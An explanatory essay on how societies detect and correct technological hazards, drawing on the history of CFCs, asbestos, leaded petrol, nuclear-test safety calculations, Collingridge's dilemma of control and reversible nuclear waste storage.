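The result depended partly on luck. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone almost a hundred times as effectively as chlorine according to Crutzen's Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), though later estimates are nearer sixty. Most chlorine is held in stable compounds, which is why the Antarctic clouds matter so much. Bromine's compounds break down easily in sunlight, so it depends much less on cold. Crutzen argued that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a catastrophic ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s. Chemists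 would probably not yet have known enough to identify the cause.

Crutzen's case is a thought experiment that assumes industry would have released comparable amounts. On that assumption, the time to act would have run out after 40 to 50 years. Working out the mechanism alone took 44 years, so no treaty could have come soon enough. Midgley's team was looking for a good refrigerant, and it preferred chlorine for reasons unrelated to the stratosphere.

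The ozone layer is recovering slowly but measurably. In the Antarctic stratosphere, the level of ozone-depleting chemicals has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to its level before the hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). If policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 international assessment cited on the same page.

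The ozone hole in any single year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, attributes to an unusually strong polar vortex. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

The exact date of recovery is less certain. Newsbomb's *Η τρύπα του όζοντος το 2026 και η πορεία προς το 2060* (2026) says Antarctic ozone could return to 1980 levels in the 2060s, while an ABC report carried in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) says the 2070s. One reason for a later date is that the treaty still lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are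 Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial emissions are slowing recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) says these emissions and space debris could together delay it by up to a decade.

### Asbestos and the disease that comes decades later

Asbestos, unlike CFCs, had an early warning. It is a fibrous mineral that resists heat, and British factories were spinning it into cloth by about 1880. In 1898, less than 20 years after large-scale use began, a government factory inspector named Lucy Deane reported that its dust was harming workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope.

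Her warning had little effect, partly because asbestos diseases develop slowly. Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, usually takes ten years or more to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, commonly takes 30 to 50 years. By then a worker may have changed jobs several times or retired, and the doctor may not ask about a factory job from 40 years earlier.

A long delay also makes a growing danger look smaller than it is. If the use of a material doubles every 15 years and the cancer it causes takes 35 years to appear, the cases doctors see today come from exposure about a fifth as large as today's (2^(35/15) ≈ 5). Officials who judge the danger by counting current patients will underestimate it fivefold, and cases will keep rising for 35 years even if they ban the material at once.

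Researchers proved the harms of asbestos one disease at a time. In 1930 Edward Merewether and Charles Price examined 363 British asbestos workers for the government and found scarred lungs in about a quarter of them. New rules on factory dust followed in 1931, but they did not protect the builders and shipyard workers who used asbestos products. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported 11 deaths from lung cancer among long-serving workers at one asbestos factory, where he would have expected fewer than one. In 1960 Christopher Wagner and his colleagues described 33 cases of mesothelioma in a mining region of South Africa, some in people who had lived near the mines but never worked with asbestos.

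Asbestos was easier to link to mesothelioma than to lung cancer because mesothelioma is rare. Lung cancer has many causes, and smoking hid the effect of asbestos. But a cluster of 33 cases of a cancer that most doctors never see needed an explanation. A new cause of a common disease can therefore kill many more people before anyone suspects it.

Companies lengthened the delay. In 1935 Sumner Simpson, president of the American manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan, wrote to a lawyer at another asbestos company that the less said about asbestos, the better off they were. Turner & Newall, which owned the factory Doll had studied, tried to stop him from publishing. CFC producers also resisted. DuPont, the largest of them, promised in 1975 to stop production if reputable evidence showed harm, but did not announce a phase-out until March 1988. Scientists anywhere could measure ozone, so DuPont could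 not keep the evidence to itself. Asbestos companies had more control over the evidence because they employed the people who were falling ill and paid for some of the research on them.

| | CFCs | Asbestos in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial use begins | about 1930 | about 1880 |
| First warning | 1974 | 1898 |
| Accepted proof | 1985–1988 | 1930 (asbestosis), 1955 (lung cancer), 1960 (mesothelioma) |
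| Use or production ends | 1996 in industrial countries, 2010 elsewhere | 1999 |
| From first warning to end | 36 years | 101 years |

Other countries stopped using asbestos decades apart. Iceland banned it, with exceptions, in 1983. The European Union's general ban took effect in 2005, and the United States ordered an end to its remaining uses of white asbestos, the most common type, only in 2024. For each worker, the harm became irreversible at some point during the years of exposure, long before any symptoms appeared. In Britain, about 2,500 people a year were still dying of mesothelioma two decades after the country's ban.

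### Late lessons and missing false alarms

Asbestos and the ozone layer both appear in the best-known collection of such cases, published in two volumes by the EU's European Environment Agency. The first volume, from 2001, covered 14 hazards, including PCBs, benzene, mad cow disease and DES, a drug that caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it while pregnant. Agriculture XPRT's *Late lessons from early warnings* lists all 14. The second volume, from 2013, added 20 more.

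The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) describes how its first volume examined whether society could have acted early enough to prevent harm. The editors mostly chose hazards whose damage was already well known. They asked experts when the first credible warning had come, what people had done about it, and what losses had resulted from acting or failing to act. The volume drew twelve lessons, including the need to pay for long-term monitoring and to look for blind spots in the science. In some cases, regulators had ignored even "loud and late" warnings, according to edie's report *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*.

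Early warnings about very different products have failed for similar reasons. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* quotes the European Environment Agency's finding that some companies put short-term profits first, "either hiding or ignoring the evidence of risk", while some scientists played risks down, sometimes under pressure from vested interests. These findings help explain how warnings fail, but they do not show how often warnings are well founded.

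Suppose that regulators receive 1,000 warnings over a century and 40 of them are right. A book about ignored warnings that came true can include all 40 but will leave out the other 960. Its readers may conclude that officials should act on every warning, although 24 out of 25 in this example were wrong. The real share of wrong warnings could be much higher or lower, and nobody can work it out from a collection of disasters, however well researched.

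The second volume tried to answer this objection. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), examined 88 cases that critics of precaution had described as false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence showed that the action had been unnecessary. Only four qualified:

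- the mass vaccination against swine flu in the United States in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on irradiated food
- the response to a feared second outbreak of southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize.

In most of the other cases, the risk was real, the science was still unsettled, or no government had regulated anything. Some were choices between one risk and another.

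This is good evidence that critics often cite false alarms carelessly. But 4 in 88, or about 5%, is not the false-alarm rate for all warnings, because the 88 came from critics' lists, which leave out warnings that were dismissed within a month and then forgotten. The definition also excludes alarms that officials rightly ignored. A critic writing for the Cambridge Network objects that it counts a warning as a false positive only if someone has taken preventive action. A few of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms.

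A better test would take every warning made in a given year, before anyone knew which were right, and follow them all for several decades. The second volume allows a very small version of this test because it includes technologies whose effects were still in dispute, such as mobile phones. A review commissioned by the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that phone use probably does not cause brain cancer. The warning that it does looks false so far, but people have used mobile phones widely for only about 30 years, and many mesotheliomas take longer than that to appear.

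## What if the safety calculation is itself wrong?

Ozone readings and hospital records eventually settled the arguments over CFCs and asbestos. Some steps offer no such evidence in advance, because the first trial could itself be the disaster. The people deciding whether to take them have only a calculation, and need to know how far to trust it. American weapons scientists relied on such calculations twice in about a decade. They correctly predicted that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the air, but badly underestimated the size of the 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo.

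### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, three years before the first nuclear test, Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might start a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, according to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023). Air is mostly nitrogen, and if it gets hot enough, nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough, the reaction would spread. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, was alarmed and, by the writer Pearl Buck's account, said all work should stop if there were even the slightest chance of this. Another physicist, Hans Bethe, dismissed the idea at once. Teller studied the problem with Emil Konopinski, and in August 1946 they and Cloyd Marvin set out the argument in a Los Alamos report.

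The fire can spread only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss is radiation. In air that hot, free electrons give off radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them, and most of it escapes without warming the surrounding air.

Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, which made the target area for a reaction about 16 times the peak value measured for neutrons hitting nitrogen. They also assumed that all the usable energy would stay where the reaction released it. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, and just above 100 billion degrees the loss was only about 1.6 times the gain.

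No bomb of the time could heat enough air to such a temperature. The smallest volume that would retain much of its fusion energy was a sphere about 57 metres in radius. On the report's figures, heating it enough would take all the energy from more than 1,000 tonnes of fissile material, and at most about 1% of a bomb's energy would be available to heat the air. The bomb in the first nuclear test, Trinity, contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. In a larger volume, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off more energy, an effect Compton had discovered.

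In their summary, the physicists called a chain reaction in air impossible, but on the last page they mentioned a "distant" possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way. They added that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable".

They finished this report a year after Trinity, although Hackaday dates it to about six months before the test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an unpublished report in 1943, so it is unclear how much of the argument existed by the July 1945 test. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that physicists knew by then that ignition was impossible, and that Enrico Fermi was joking when he offered to take bets on it. Teller was less categorical that October, when he told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test because "our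 conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts". He was arguing that a hydrogen bomb would be safe, so he had a reason to make the earlier risk look larger.

The physicists were probably satisfied with their answer before Trinity without having measured the reaction. Later work supported them. In 1979 two Livermore physicists calculated that even the oceans would burn only if they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons.

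### What went wrong at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a new hydrogen bomb design at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual yield was 15 megatons, still the largest of any American nuclear explosion.

For decades, historians and weapons scientists blamed a mistake about lithium. The lithium in the bomb's fuel was about 40% lithium-6 and the rest lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, which fuses easily. In the usual account, the designers treated lithium-7 as nearly useless, but fast neutrons split it too, and the extra tritium this produced made the explosion much bigger. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) gives a version of this story and asks whether the safety argument for a particle collider could be flawed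 in the same way.

In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) call the explanation false. They work at Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, and they agree that the designers knew little about lithium-7. A paper published on the day of the test put one route from lithium-7 to tritium at about a seventh of the modern value for the whole process. By July, a Los Alamos report had come close to the modern value. But when Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern codes, it found that lithium-7 had added little to the yield. Scientists at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick speculate that the designers may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme pressure.

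Radioactive fallout reached inhabited atolls within hours. The official history *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) puts the number of islanders who received excessive doses at about 665. The task force that ran the test had to evacuate Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik. The fallout also sickened the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Rongelap became uninhabitable, according to *Castle BRAVO at 70*, a National Security Archive notice introducing declassified documents on the test.

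Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the atolls would have been contaminated even at the expected yield. The designers had told the task force in February that 15 megatons was possible and "should be allowed for in safety considerations". William Ogle, who led the scientific group, based the distances for aircraft on an even higher yield, which may have saved their crews.

The islanders had no such protection, because the planners had misjudged the fallout. Before Mike, a 10.4-megaton test in 1952, the previous task force had moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. Monitors then found surprisingly little fallout, apparently because most of the debris had dispersed high in the atmosphere. The planners of the 1954 tests concluded that fallout was not a realistic hazard, and with budgets shrinking they tried to avoid evacuations. But Bravo exploded on a coral reef, lifting heavy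 fragments that soon fell back to earth. The winds at the important heights also differed from the forecast by about 10 degrees in the wrong direction. An error of that size was normal, and the plan seems to have left too little room for it.

Kunkle and Ristvet wrote for the institutions that inherited responsibility for the Bravo test, but their evidence on the cloud is strong. A 7-megaton test that April produced a cloud almost as large as Bravo's, and every 1954 test at Bikini left measurable contamination on Rongelap. Even so, a smaller Bravo explosion would probably have meant lower doses.

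Bravo's yield was more than twice the prediction, and an error that large would have eliminated the earlier calculation's safety margin of 1.6. But the margin was that small only under assumptions chosen to exaggerate the danger, and at a temperature no existing bomb could create. Bravo's designers, by contrast, were making a best estimate, which could miss in either direction.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

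Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain how to allow for such errors. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report can give only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The people deciding need P(X), the probability of catastrophe all told:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the chance of disaster would be only one in a thousand. The total is

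(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001,

or just over one in a million. That is 1,000 times the risk in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The first row of the table shows this case, and the others change one number at a time.

| Calculated risk | Chance of a flawed argument | Chance of disaster if flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
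| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |

Making the calculated risk a thousand times smaller hardly changes the total risk, whereas checking the argument, or finding separate reasons to expect no disaster if it fails, changes it a great deal. This matters little for ordinary risks, because an extra one in a million makes no practical difference to a calculated risk of 10%.

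Arguments may fail more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical research, which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading journals do. The rate may be lower in physics, but papers can also contain serious errors and never be retracted.

"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three places where an argument can fail. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave out something that matters in the case at hand. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, such as the confusion of metric and imperial units that destroyed a Mars spacecraft in 1999. The paper's main example of a failed model is Bravo, but Bates and Chadwick now reject the lithium-7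 explanation it relies on. The prediction for Bravo was still wrong, but nobody can say with confidence whether the theory, the model or the calculation was at fault.

More uncertainty could just as well lower a middling risk estimate as raise it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. If there were a 90% chance that that argument was wrong, the risk in the example would still be about one in ten million, or 100 times the reported figure.

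### Particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that the collisions might create a black hole, cause empty space to collapse into a lower-energy state, or produce "strange matter" that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or stars.

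One analysis behind RHIC's safety report put the risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was meant to rule out.

In 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument that the Earth's survival shows such disasters are rare. People can observe the universe only from a planet that has survived, so they would find the Earth intact even if such disasters were common. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets form and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year, which supported the original conclusion.

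Ord and colleagues calculated how unlikely an LHC disaster would have to be if society accepted an expected loss of 1,000 lives. Since the end of the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability had to be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good basis for assuming it was that low, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be treated as final.

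Nobody knows how to estimate these last two numbers, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have "very little idea" of the chance of disaster if the argument fails. That chance could be far lower than 0.15%, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. An arithmetical error by Konopinski, for example, would not have made the air any easier to burn. So the total of one in a million is no more reliable than the two guesses behind it. The formula is more useful for exposing false precision. Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote an analysis of black holes at the LHC, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. As *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) points out, the chance that such a figure is wrong is much larger than the figure itself.

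The LHC has since run for years without harm, but that does not settle the dispute, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived whether the risk was one in a billion or one in a million.

### What independent review can repair

Independent review is best at catching slips in the calculation. A second team that starts from the same equations and writes its own program is unlikely to make the same mistake with units. Ord and colleagues recommend having a "red" team argue for the danger while a "blue" team makes a neutral assessment, because people who want a particular answer tend to find it. Reviewers from another discipline can help too, as civil engineers did when they challenged Livermore's physicists over the clay shale in Panama.

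Separate arguments for the same conclusion protect against deeper errors. Mangano and Steven Giddings gave three that the LHC was safe. They argued first that any black hole it made would decay almost at once. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. If that argument also failed, either the black hole would need longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

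Extra arguments help less if they can fail together. Suppose two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are unrelated, both fail one time in a million. If one flaw in ten comes from an assumption the two arguments share, both fail about one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. Reviewers seldom know which case they are in. For example, many physicists could have checked Kelvin's arithmetic without discovering radioactivity.

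Reviewers can also check the wrong quantity. Before Bravo, the scientists estimated an upper limit for the explosion's yield that turned out to be about right. To help the people of Rongelap, someone needed to question what the planners had concluded from the missing fallout in 1952, rather than check the yield again.

A later review depends on what people wrote down. Bates and Chadwick had modern codes and a second laboratory to check their work, but few documents explain how Los Alamos resolved the discrepancy in Bravo's yield at the time. They think the reason for the discrepancy may never be fully understood.

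## Why is a technology hard to withdraw, and can it be built to be undone?

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what he called the dilemma of control to explain why societies often keep using a technology after learning that it does harm. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to say what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, change is slow and expensive.

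Collingridge's main example was the car. According to Croy's (1996) retelling in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, engineers could easily have altered the car's design in 1908, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the dependence on oil. Today everyone can see these effects, but the car is much harder to change.

Collingridge argued that technologies become hard to withdraw through entrenchment, mainly because other technologies come to depend on them. A country giving up petrol cars in 1908 would have had to compensate a few workshops. Today it would also have to deal with refineries, filling stations, and suburbs that people can reach only by car.

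Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* describes other obstacles that Collingridge identified. Competing firms may all try to improve the same design and stop looking for alternatives. Experts whose work depends on a technology tend to deflect criticism of it. Planners can also get caught in what he called a "hedging circle". Electricity planners who fear shortages build enough power stations to meet a high forecast of demand. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply by using more, so the forecast comes true and seems to justify building more of the same stations.

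### Leaded petrol, from warning to withdrawal

Leaded petrol shows how much of the delay in withdrawing a technology can come from entrenchment, because scientists warned of the danger before the product was widely used. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted to stop engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too soon. Its chemist Thomas Midgley, who later helped to develop CFCs, found that the compound tetraethyl lead prevented it. According to Needleman and Gee in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the United States Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted that the company had no experimental data.

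In October 1924 five workers at one New Jersey plant died of lead poisoning within about a week, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. The US Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted there that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. His prediction describes the same problem as Collingridge's dilemma, which was formulated 55 years later.

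The conference lasted less than seven hours. The Surgeon General had meant to spend days on alternatives to lead, but the speakers hardly mentioned them. Alcohol was the obvious one. In 1921 Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting on petrol containing 30% alcohol and praised it as clean and free of knock, though he thought making enough alcohol from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. About two dozen other industrial countries were already using such blends. By April 1925, with money invested in lead, he and his superior were telling the public that no other known material would work.

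A government committee then spent seven months studying 252 garage workers, drivers and factory workers. It found no good grounds for a ban but warned that longer exposure might prove harmful, and it asked for the research to continue. The Public Health Service never did the research. For the next 40 years, the lead industry paid for all the studies of the additive.

Leaded petrol became entrenched quickly. By 1937 at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. The Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil had set up to make the additive, would not let dealers who sold alcohol blends trade in it wholesale. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol as a health risk. Government tests in 1933 found that a blend with 20% alcohol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, but nobody published the report. When Thomas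 Reed of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began studying alcohol fuel in 1974, he didn't know anyone had worked on it before. By then people had lost the factories and much of the knowledge they needed to replace lead.

The industry's scientists also lacked a baseline. Robert Kehoe, its leading toxicologist, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same plant. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and harmless. When critics objected, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead there too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson explained that these comparisons proved nothing, because industry had spread lead so widely that no unexposed group was left. Modern people carried some 600 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge used Kehoe as an example of the danger of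 letting a few experts dominate a field.

### What finally removed the lead

Lead began to disappear from fuel because it was incompatible with another technology, the catalytic converter. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit converters to meet a new law on air pollution. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter, so new cars needed unleaded fuel. The car industry's dependence on lead had protected the additive, but the industry now had a commercial reason to get rid of it.

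The United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also ordered a gradual reduction in lead for health reasons in 1973. The manufacturers sued and won at first, but lost on appeal in 1976. An industry advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. Herbert Needleman, whose research linked lead to lower intelligence in children, recalled learning over dinner with a man from DuPont that the company would not spend $100 million on developing a safer additive because its economists expected petrol sales to level off. The manufacturers had attacked Needleman's work and character, so he was not a neutral witness, but his account fits Collingridge's theory. A company can keep earning for years from factories it has already paid for, while a replacement requires new investment.

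Germany moved faster, lowering the permitted lead content of petrol in 1972 and again in 1976. The cost to its economy seems to have been insignificant, despite predictions that it would be large. European trade rules prevented it from banning leaded petrol, so in the 1980s it used taxes to make unleaded petrol cheaper.

How long the withdrawal took depends on when one starts counting.

| Starting point | Years to the end of leaded petrol in the United States (1995) | Years to the end of road use worldwide (2021) |
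|---|---|---|
| 1925: experts warn the Surgeon General's conference | 70 | 96 |
| 1966: Senate hearings challenge the industry's account | 29 | 55 |
| 1977: EPA concludes that airborne lead can damage the brain without obvious symptoms | 18 | 44 |

If general recognition came in 1977, the recognition lag was 52 years, counted from 1925, even though the warning was already public. The withdrawal lag was then 18 years in the United States and 44 worldwide. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles, in July 2021, according to *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). UNEP had campaigned for 19 years to end these sales, and it estimates that ending them will prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Some small aircraft still burn leaded fuel.

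Withdrawing lead worked well for children born later. The average American child's blood lead level fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Withdrawing it did much less for those who had already grown up with lead, because most of the damage it does to a child's brain is permanent. The lead that settled in soil will stay there for centuries.

### Choosing what can be corrected

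Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people could correct later. He thought that early predictions would usually fail, so early control based on them would fail too. People still often take his dilemma as an argument for controlling technologies early. The Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog that opposes such controls, presents early control as his implied solution.

Collingridge called a decision "corrigible", or easy to correct, if "the mistake can be discovered quickly and cheaply" and put right at little cost. A planner comparing two options should therefore ask how much it would cost to watch for harm, how much damage a mistake would do before anyone could respond, and how long a correction would take and how much it would cost. Keeping several options open helps, because a society then doesn't depend on any one of them. Collingridge was wary of projects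 with long construction times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle, and the canal that was to be dug through Panama with nuclear explosives would have had all of them too.

Building several small power stations instead of one large one can cost more per megawatt, but it lets a region stop if demand falls short. Suppose a region expects to need 1,000 megawatts of new generating capacity. It can build one large station for $1 billion, or ten small ones for $120 million each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost $200 million more in total. If demand stops growing after the region has built three of them, it has spent $360 million, $640 million less than the large station would have cost.

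By the same test, alcohol was a better fuel additive than lead in 1925. Doctors already knew that lead accumulates in the body, and because it is an element, it never breaks down in soil. A slow poison is also expensive to monitor, since doctors would have to follow many people for years. If alcohol had proved harmful, refiners could have stopped adding it without leaving a lasting residue in every city. People could have seen this difference without predicting lead's effect on children's intelligence. Alcohol's disadvantage was its price, and a government would have had to persuade drivers to pay it.

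### Can anyone know in advance what will be easy to correct?

Croy thinks that Collingridge undermined his own remedy. If nobody could foresee air pollution in 1908, nobody could estimate the cost of monitoring it. The region choosing power stations has the same problem. Whether it should pay the extra $200 million for flexibility depends on how likely the forecast is to be wrong, and decision theorists can't calculate what that flexibility is worth without the probabilities. Mistakes may also turn out to be rare or trivial, and then the money is wasted. Croy thinks a less flexible approach may be just as reasonable when people urgently need a result, such as a treatment for AIDS.

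Collingridge would have replied that flexibility depends on the system, and that one can judge it without predicting how the system will interact with the world. That is partly true. An engineer can tell that a dam will be harder to remove than a pump, but this doesn't show whether the pump is worth its extra cost. Croy proposes a weaker rule, that some of the options developers are working on should always be corrigible. This rule requires less foresight, and it would have kept alcohol in use as a gasoline additive alongside lead.

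In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) warn that if people took Collingridge's criteria seriously, they might develop no new technologies at all. Genus and Stirling point out that Collingridge wanted changes small enough to reverse, whereas tackling climate change seems to require fast and very large ones. They suggest that many small changes can add up to a transformation, but admit that the tension remains. A partial answer is to compare a new technology with what it would replace. A wind farm is a large investment, but removing its turbines is easier than removing carbon dioxide from the air.

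Liebert and Schmidt also question three assumptions behind the dilemma:

- **Time.** Innovation moves in one direction, from research to product to market, so that there is a clear "early" and "late".
- **Knowledge.** Useful knowledge means factual predictions of consequences.
- **Power.** Control comes from outside, mainly from politicians.

Some argue that much research now has practical purposes from the start, so people can examine the researchers' aims long before they can measure any effects. Researchers can also change direction themselves. This weakens the claim that nobody can know anything useful early, but examining aims would have helped little with CFCs, whose inventors only wanted safer refrigerators.

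Genus and Stirling are more concerned about who makes the correction. Collingridge wanted the affected groups to share power, each with a veto, but he did not explain how to identify them or how they could prevail against powerful companies. Lead, for example, harmed children most, and the people who spoke for them in 1925 had no power to stop sales. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars of responsible innovation often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his ideas about sharing power. Genus and Stirling also want institutions that expose disagreement between experts. The Public Health Service failed to do this when it left lead research to the industry.

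### Is the dilemma as general as Collingridge thought?

*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016, UCLA Law Review) argues that the record of controlling such risks since 1980 is better than Collingridge's dilemma suggests. A new machine may cause harm in a familiar way. Engineers designing an unfamiliar engine, for example, already know what soot and carbon monoxide do, so regulators need not start from nothing. Regulators usually act late, but they catch up. Parson counts this as success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden or irreversible damage.

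Lead fits that qualification better than the main claim. People had known since antiquity that lead is toxic, but regulators took half a century to act, partly because the harm from small doses was new to them. Parson says the hardest environmental disputes usually come from newly discovered kinds of harm like this, and gives CFCs as an example.

Parson also disputes Collingridge's view of nuclear power, which both men treat as a leading case. Operators run a small number of reactors and can build several layers of protection into each. People fear a meltdown, so strict rules face little political opposition. Parson cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl accident and compares it with an estimated 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power stations in the United States in 2010 alone.

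These figures show that a large, inflexible technology can be fairly safe, but not that it is easy to withdraw. A country that closes its reactors after decades without an accident still has to put the waste somewhere, and Parson himself counts waste disposal among the "most serious unresolved risks" of nuclear power.

Parson wants governments to act earlier on technologies with poorly understood risks, sometimes by restricting research, and then tighten or loosen the rules as they learn more. This would apply Collingridge's advice to the rules as well as to the technology. It would also give technical agencies more power to act on less evidence, and Parson accepts that this raises questions of democratic accountability. Rules can also become hard to change once companies have invested in meeting them.

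### Nuclear waste that people could bring back up

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The usual plan is to bury it several hundred metres down in stable rock, so that safety does not depend on guards or governments lasting that long. Some countries also require that the waste containers be retrievable, in case workers find a fault in the repository or someone invents a better treatment.

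Nuclear waste gets harder to retrieve at each stage of closing the repository. While the tunnels are open, workers can run the loading machines in reverse, provided the containers are intact and the tunnels have kept their shape. Once the tunnels are filled, workers have to dig out the filling first. After the shafts are sealed, they have to open a new mine in radioactive surroundings.

France plans to build a nuclear waste repository, Cigéo, about 500 metres down in clay in the east of the country. A 2006 law requires it to remain reversible for at least 100 years. A 2016 law defines reversibility as the ability of successive generations either to continue building and running the repository in stages or to reconsider earlier choices. Operation must begin with a pilot phase that includes trial removals of waste containers, and only Parliament can authorise final closure. At least on paper,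 the law partly answers Genus and Stirling's question about who makes the correction. Andra, the national waste agency, applied for permission to build Cigéo in January 2023. Approval requires a technical review by the nuclear safety authority, a public inquiry and finally a government decree.

The main objection is that keeping a repository open can make it less safe. Air dries and cracks the clay near the tunnels and can speed up corrosion. People have to ventilate the tunnels, pump out water and maintain the supports. If a war or an economic collapse interrupts this work, an open repository is in a worse state than a sealed one. Easy access also helps anyone who wants to steal radioactive material. Sealing the tunnels early removes these dangers but makes any mistake more expensive to correct.

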